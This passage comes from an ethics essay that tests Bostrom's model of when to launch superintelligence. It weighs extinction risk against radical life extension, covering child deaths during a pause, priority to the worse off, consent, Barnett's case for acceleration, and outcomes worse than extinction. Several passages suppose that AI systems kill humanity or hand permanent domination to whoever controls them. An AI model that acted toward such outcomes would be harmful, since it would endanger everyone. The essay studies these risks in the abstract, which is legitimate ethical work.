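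People may also value their thousandth extra year less than their tenth. Few of us would accept a coin toss that either doubled our remaining years or killed us at once. To represent this, Bostrom raises the number of years to a power, which health economists typically estimate at 0.74. A life of 1,400 years is then worth 14 times as much as a life of 40 years, instead of 35 times.

Making life after a success twice as good changes little by itself, because the length of that life already dominates the sum. It changes a lot when combined with discounting, because the next few decades then make up most of the value, and waiting means spending ten years of them in the world as it is. With real death rates, the break-even risk for the living rises from 10.8% to 25%, a bigger change than counting the cohort makes under any rule.

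The cohort's effect has the same direction in every row, because changing the value of a year doesn't change how many children die before the launch or how each rule treats prevented births.

### How bad it is to die in early childhood

A failed launch in 2036 would kill children aged up to ten. The calculations count a baby's death as the loss of her entire future. This is in line with deprivationism, which *Premature Death as a Normative Concept* defines as the view that death harms a person to the extent that it deprives them of good things they would otherwise have had.

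That leaves open how much longer the children killed in 2036 would otherwise have lived. They would have had about 71 more years on average if nobody had launched, or 1,400 if the launch had succeeded. The calculations don't depend on the answer, because they compare children's life expectancy under each policy rather than measure the harm of a particular death.

Joseph Millum observes that standard measures in health policy, such as the quality-adjusted life year, compare deaths this way. This method implies that the worst time to die is usually the beginning of life. Many people disagree. *The badness of death and priorities in health* quotes one writer who finds the death of a twenty-year-old woman intuitively worse than that of a two-month-old girl.

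Jeff McMahan's time-relative interest account explains why. *Severity and death* expresses it as b = w × r, where b is the badness of the death, w is the well-being lost and r is the strength of the relations that would have connected the person now with the person later. A newborn has almost no psychological connection with the adult she would become, so r is small. *Life years at stake* uses the account to justify a proposal by Dean Jamison and colleagues to multiply the years a child loses by dying by a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 early in life.

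Suppose the weight rises steadily from 0 at birth to 1 at age ten. It averages a half across the children alive at the end of the pause, which halves the harm that a late catastrophe does to them. Under Thomas's hard rule, the break-even risk falls from 31.1% to 30.2%. With real death rates it falls from 12.4% to about 11.2%, partly because most children who die of ordinary causes during the pause are babies, whose deaths now count for little. Counting the cohort still favours speed, but less strongly.

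But it isn't clear that the weight belongs in today's decision at all. Suppose Clare could conceive either a child who would die at a week old or one who would live to eighty. On McMahan's account, the first child's death would be a fairly small misfortune for that child. Any wide view must still imply that Clare should conceive the second, because when we compare future people by place, we compare whole lives, and a life of one week is far shorter than a life of eighty years.

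The weight is more appropriate in 2036, when the children exist and their deaths are at stake. In the earlier example, waiting a second decade lowers the launch risk from 7.0% to 2.4%. In 2036 the children are at most ten and have an average weight of a half, so the 7.0% counts as 3.5%. Ten years later they all have full weight, so the 2.4% counts in full. The weighting therefore reduces the advantage of waiting from about 4.5 percentage points to about one. Taken alone, the account implies that we have a reason to take our risks while the children are very young, which is hard to accept.

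The weight creates a further problem for existence-counting views. If a baby's death counts for almost nothing but a prevented birth counts as the loss of 1,400 years, then never existing is far worse for a child than dying in her first week. Giving prevented births a weight of zero would avoid this result, but then they would no longer count as losses. Anyone who wants to count prevented births should therefore value whole lives, as Parfit does, and leave the weight out.

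The time-relative interest account remains disputed. McMahan's *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* replies to two objections from Tim Campbell that McMahan calls "ingenious and powerful". In *The Badness of Dying Early*, Broome describes two ways to interpret the account, raises a problem for each, and defends the common intuition about infants in a different way.

### Priority to the worse off

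Many people think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from one.

The argument depends on how we decide who is badly off. If we count people with few years left as badly off, we give extra weight to the old, who want speed. If we count people who have lived few years so far, we give extra weight to the young, who have time to wait. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old will both die at thirty unless they get a treatment that would let them live to fifty, and there is only one dose. The second measure gives the ten-year-old the stronger claim, which seems implausible. He thinks total lifespan is a more plausible measure because it treats the two alike.

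Judging people by total lifespan gives children in rich countries less weight, because they can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. Bostrom leaves open whether the same is true in poor countries, because many babies there die young but those who survive can expect fairly long lives. Most children born during the pause will be born in poor countries.

We can use the child death rates given earlier to estimate how waiting would affect these children, assuming that a successful launch would save every child at once. On an existence-counting view, waiting is better for a child born in sub-Saharan Africa only if today's launch risk is above about 10%. The threshold is about 4.5% in Southern Asia and well under 1% in Europe and Northern America. The poorest children therefore have the most to gain from speed, and giving them priority weakens the case for caution that comes from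 counting the cohort. It doesn't reverse that case, because 10% is still slightly below the 10.8% threshold for people alive today. Wider access to existing medicine would also be a much safer way to help the poorest children.

Other views of lifespan favour the young. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about seventy but not much better to live beyond that. Success is then worth far less and most of the potential loss falls on the young, so he concludes that the best launch date would be significantly later. On a rough estimate with real death rates, the break-even risk for people alive today would fall from 10.8% to between 2% and 3%.

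Including the children could then favour speed, even on an existence-counting view. A child who dies during the pause loses nearly all the good of a life, whereas most adults who die have already had most of theirs. The average loss from these deaths is almost three years per child and less than one year per person now alive. If an immediate launch would save all these children, they do better under a pause only when today's risk is above about 6%, so including them favours speed. If it would save only a third of them, the effect of including them is close to zero.

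Bostrom thinks we should reject the full cup view here. Old age now often brings illness and loneliness, and a successful launch might remove both. Even today, more than two-thirds of the hospital patients aged eighty and over in one study would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

The related "fair innings" view holds that dying young is unfair because the person misses out on a normal lifespan that others got. If it became normal to live to 500, a fair innings would presumably grow too. A five-year-old killed in 2036 would have a strong complaint. Before she is conceived, that complaint can count under the hard rule as a reason to launch before she is born, but once she is conceived it is a reason to wait. Children under fifteen who are already alive have similar complaints and outnumber the cohort, so a fair innings view probably favours waiting overall.

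We can also combine priority with McMahan's account. *Parfitian Priority, Gene Therapy, and Disability* considers the worry that priority for those with the shortest lives would put embryos first. If we factor in time-relative interests, a five-year-old with a life-threatening illness can have a stronger claim than a newborn, even though the newborn's life would be shorter.

### Preferences and consent

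Counting the children answers only part of Haggstrom's criticism of Bostrom. He also objects that Bostrom's model measures how long and how well people live, and mostly ignores what they want. If you asked the average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would dismiss the question as crazy. Someone might reply that people are confused about their own interests. Haggstrom calls that paternalism, and says he doesn't favour imposing a 95% risk of killing everyone to give people a chance at very long lives.

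He thinks a launch should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Even he finds it excessive to require everyone's consent, which would amount to a ban, but he faults Bostrom for not discussing consent at all. In reply to a similar complaint on the forum, Bostrom said that we can work out how a choice affects various interests without deciding who should make it.

Consent becomes harder once we include the cohort. Adding the children's years to the sum counts their interests, but they can't agree to anything before they are conceived, and the oldest will be nine in 2036. Their parents could speak for them then, but nobody can yet speak as their parent, because the policy we choose affects which children there will be.

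Several readers of Bostrom's paper objected that existing people want their children to have happy lives and want humanity to survive. Bostrom thinks the first point may make little difference, because old people's concern for their grandchildren and young people's concern for their elders roughly cancel out. He sets aside the desire for humanity to survive.

The wish for humanity to survive is easy to add, even for a necessitarian, because it belongs to people who already exist. If each of them values it as much as 140 more years of their own life, a tenth of what a success would bring, the break-even risk for living people alone falls from 29.5% to 27.1%, or from 10.8% to 9.8% with real death rates. Counting the cohort on an existence-counting view lowers the risk by about as much. The wish still counts separately once we include the children, because a parent's hopes for a child are separate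 from the child's own interest in living.

It is unclear how strongly people hold this wish. The economics writer Matthew Barnett doubts that it outweighs their concern for their own lives and families. He points to falling birth rates, weak climate policy and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. The birth rates are poor evidence, because someone who wants only one child may still care a great deal whether other people have children. The survey is better evidence, though its participants could have thought extinction very bad without thinking it uniquely bad.

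### Killing 97% to save 3%

Bostrom's simplest model accepts a risk of up to 97%, and he remarks that we could read the risk as the share of humanity that dies. One critic argued that, on this reading, the model implies we should kill 97% of people if doing so would give the other 3% 1,400 years of life, which almost everyone would find horrifying. The critic added that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse if we care even slightly about future generations, because if everyone died, nobody would be left to have children.

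Bostrom replied that the model only shows when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable, and that his later models include more of what matters. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same. If some people live for centuries while others die, the outcome is very unequal, even if everyone had the same chance beforehand.

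The critic answered that the later models have the same structure but less extreme figures. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's basic timing model is when the risk is still 32%.

Counting only the pause cohort doesn't distinguish the two deals, because the expected number of children is the same in both if births fall in proportion to the population. Later generations matter on an existence-counting view, because the survivors could rebuild the population. On Thomas's hard rule, the extra lives are surplus and we ignore them, so the critic's tiebreaker works only for people who think a prevented birth is a loss. The objection to killing most of humanity for the benefit of the rest doesn't depend on future generations, so no way of counting the children answers it.

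### Outcomes worse than extinction

Some readers also objected that a launch could do worse than kill us, since the people who control a superintelligence might use it to dominate everyone else permanently. This matters a great deal for the children, because miserable lives still count under existence-neutral views, even though good lives that never happen do not.

In the original example, with a 20% risk today, waiting leaves each matched child 93 years worse off on the hard rule. Now suppose that a quarter of the failures kill no one but leave everybody with lives as long as those after a success, and as bad as those lives would be good. If safety work reduces both kinds of failure equally, waiting leaves each matched child 48 years better off, because an early launch may now fill the places with suffering people as well as risk leaving them empty. Waiting becomes better for these children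 once about one failure in six is of this kind. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how easily the existence-neutral case for speed could fail.

### Barnett's defence of acceleration

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) defends moving fast mainly for the sake of people alive today. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. He estimates that nearly a billion people would die during the longer delay, though the UN's projections imply about 700 million.

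His second verdict still holds when we count the children born during the pause. If waiting ten years lowered the risk from 2% to 1%, people alive today would lose an average of 87 years each by waiting, given real death rates. The children would lose 37 years each even if we count prevented births, because ordinary child deaths would outweigh the small gain in safety. On an existence-counting view, the verdict reverses only if we include about four centuries of later births.

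Barnett objects to sums of that kind because they make everyone now alive "a rounding error". That is a fair complaint about counting every future generation, but it doesn't apply to existence-neutral views or to counting the pause cohort, since people now alive outnumber that cohort by six to one.

Barnett also argues that if AI systems killed us, they would probably build a civilisation of their own, whereas an asteroid would leave the future empty. If those systems had good lives, an existence-counting view might treat them as making up for some of the prevented births. He sees no justification for assuming that only biological minds can have moral value. But for his argument to work, the machines would have to be conscious and their lives would have to go well. Even then, the children killed by a late launch would lose their lives whoever came afterwards.

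The most important disagreement is about whether waiting would make us safer. Barnett says that cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them, and he expects the same of AI. The comparison is weakest for a launch that might kill everyone, since nobody could learn from that failure. But he may be right that experience with less powerful systems would improve safety more than a long halt.

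If the risk doesn't fall, counting the children can't justify a pause. They would face the same danger when the pause ended, and some would have died of ordinary causes in the meantime. With a 20% risk today and real death rates, people alive today gain from a ten-year wait if safety work lowers the risk by more than about 3.7% a year. On an existence-counting view, the children gain if the risk falls by more than about 1.6% a year. Below that rate, their interests favour speed on both existence-counting and existence-neutral views.

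### Common errors

Anyone repeating these calculations should watch for the following mistakes:

- Counting a prevented birth under one option only. On Thomas's rule with a 30% risk, for example, multiplying the loss per matched child by all 1.3 billion places instead of the 910 million matched ones inflates the case for speed from 129 billion life-years to over 180 billion.
- Using adult death rates for children.
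- Treating babies already on the way as people whose existence depends on the policy.
- Blaming every child death on the pause.
- Applying the 97% figure to a temporary pause.
- Discounting the deaths of babies but not prevented births.
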